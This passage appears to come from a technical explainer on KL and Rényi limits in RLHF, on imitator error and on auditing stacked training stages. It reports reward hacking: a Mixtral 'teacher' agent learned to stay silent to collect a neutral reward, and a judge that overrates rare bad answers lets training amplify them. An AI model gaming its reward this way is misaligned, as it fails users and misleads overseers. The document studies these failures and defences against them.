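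Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy tails, in which the probability of exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as an exponential of some power of x. This class excludes the power-law example. In their experiments, higher Rényi orders reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than KL did. Because common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, the researchers added heavy tails to the reward artificially or searched for inputs that exploit it.

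The optimal policy under a Rényi limit isn't an exponential tilt. At order 2, it drops every answer whose reward is below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their reward exceeds it. Applying two such stages multiplies these weights, but their strengths don't add as they do for exponential tilts. The bounds M₁ and M₂ still multiply.

### When the reference only approximates people

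In practice the reference is a model, π̂_H, that learned to imitate people. The ratio to real human behaviour therefore has another factor:

π(y)/π_H(y) = [π(y)/π̂_H(y)] × [π̂_H(y)/π_H(y)]

An imitation error acts like an unrecorded stage at the start of training. If people do something one time in a billion and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, the error has multiplied that behaviour's probability by 1,000. Standard training does little to prevent this because it minimizes KL(π_H ‖ π̂_H), which heavily penalizes an imitator for making common human behaviour rare but hardly at all for making inhuman behaviour slightly too common.

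Cohen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning will exploit this gap. In a new situation, a careful Bayesian imitator can't rule out that people would switch to some simple behaviour it has never seen, so it gives that behaviour some probability. Policies with nearly maximal reward can also have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly optimal reward while keeping its KL from the imitator below a limit. This limit depends on the complexity of the event, the reward and the target value, but not on how unlikely people are to act that way. More training data makes the simplest unprecedented events more complex, but extremely slowly.

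An experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model that also served as the reference. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour less reliably. An automated judge preferred the unoptimized model's transcripts 85% of the time against the 10-nat agent and 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent.

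A KL of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference does one time in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the agent's KL from human behaviour was probably more than 10 nats. Most of the KL came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added little. With the same total KL budget, the agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking total KL instead of KL per token.

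Stacking can produce a change this large without any single stage looking extreme. Suppose an imitator gives some behaviour a probability of one in 22,000, and five stages at β = 0.5 each give it a reward 1 higher than the alternatives. Together, the stages add 10 to its log-odds, raising its probability to about one half. The largest KL between a stage and its own reference is 0.43 nats, and the five KLs add up to 0.59. But the final policy's KL from the imitator is 4.3 nats, and the behaviour is 11,000 times as likely as it was under the imitator.

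The theorem concerns an idealized learner that no computer can run. The experiment resulted in bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and it did not show that optimal policies are simple. Silence was a simple behaviour, but not because it earned a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the demonstrator that remains plausible. If the true model is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than a person would. A bound on KL or M relative to the imitator then also holds relative to people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody has a practical way to build it for language models, and staying this close to people may limit performance.

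### What a developer can audit

Developers can first record the human baseline by keeping a random sample of unfiltered human answers and a model that imitates them. The answers remain useful even if the model is imperfect, because a later model may imitate them better.

For each later stage, the record should include the reference policy, the sampling distribution, β, the reward function and its units, and any normalization or clipping. It should also include the number of reference resets and the fraction of examples that each filter kept, which directly gives that filter's factor in M. An auditor can use this information to compute the intended total tilt.

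The auditor can measure the actual result by sampling answers from the final model and estimating its KL from the imitator of the unfiltered sample. The answers with the largest log-ratios most need human review. Sampling can't establish M, because a sample of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing one that the final model gives one time in 100,000. When the stages are close to exact tilts, the auditor can instead calculate M from the highest possible reward and the average of exp(λr) over human answers.

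Clipping, which caps extreme log-ratios, can hide the ones that matter most. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies training objectives that use clipping. The resulting error is at most β times the average amount that clipping removes. A higher cap removes less but makes the estimate noisier, so it requires more samples. It makes sense for an audit to keep the unclipped values and report how often clipping occurred.

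Auditors also need to check the reward on the answers that training promotes. *How to post-train on a surrogate* analyses a judge that scores ordinary answers correctly but overrates a few rare bad ones. Suppose bad answers make up 0.1% of the base model's output, and the judge gives them a reward of 1 and good answers a reward of 0. A sample of 100 base answers has about a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. Four successive stages at β = 0.5 raise the share of bad answers to 0.7%, 5%, 29% and then 75%.

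The paper's solution, envelope sampling, collects expert labels on answers that could become common under any reward close to the judge's. In its simplified model, where each label corrects the judge on only one answer, the number of labels needed grows as bad answers become rarer if the samples come from the base model, but not if they come from the envelope. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with base-model samples left reward hacking in place, while envelope samples reduced it.

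### Selection before the data were collected

An audit of the data alone can't show how strongly people or algorithms selected it beforehand. Suppose the data follows a distribution q(y) proportional to π_H(y) w(y), where π_H is the human policy and w(y) is the positive weight that earlier selection gave to answer y. For any other positive weights w′, a human policy proportional to q(y)/w′(y), selected with weights w′, would produce the same distribution. More examples give a better estimate of q but don't separate π_H from w.

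Suppose 45% of the answers in an archive are approved. A developer trains an imitator on the archive and applies two stages at β = 0.5, which raises approval to 98%. Each row of the table is consistent with this archive.

| Approval among people | Strength of earlier selection | M of the final policy relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 2 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 98 |

The developer would see the same data, training logs and final model in all three cases. If the earlier selection removed some answers entirely, the developer also can't tell from the data what is missing.

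Outside information can narrow the range. If people chose each archived answer from four candidates, the selection made no answer more than four times as likely, so it contributes a factor of at most 4 to M. Records of rejected answers or an unfiltered sample from the same population would also help. A random sample of 400 answers is enough to estimate a 10% approval rate to within about three percentage points. But even a large unfiltered sample may contain no examples of behaviour that people show one time in a million.
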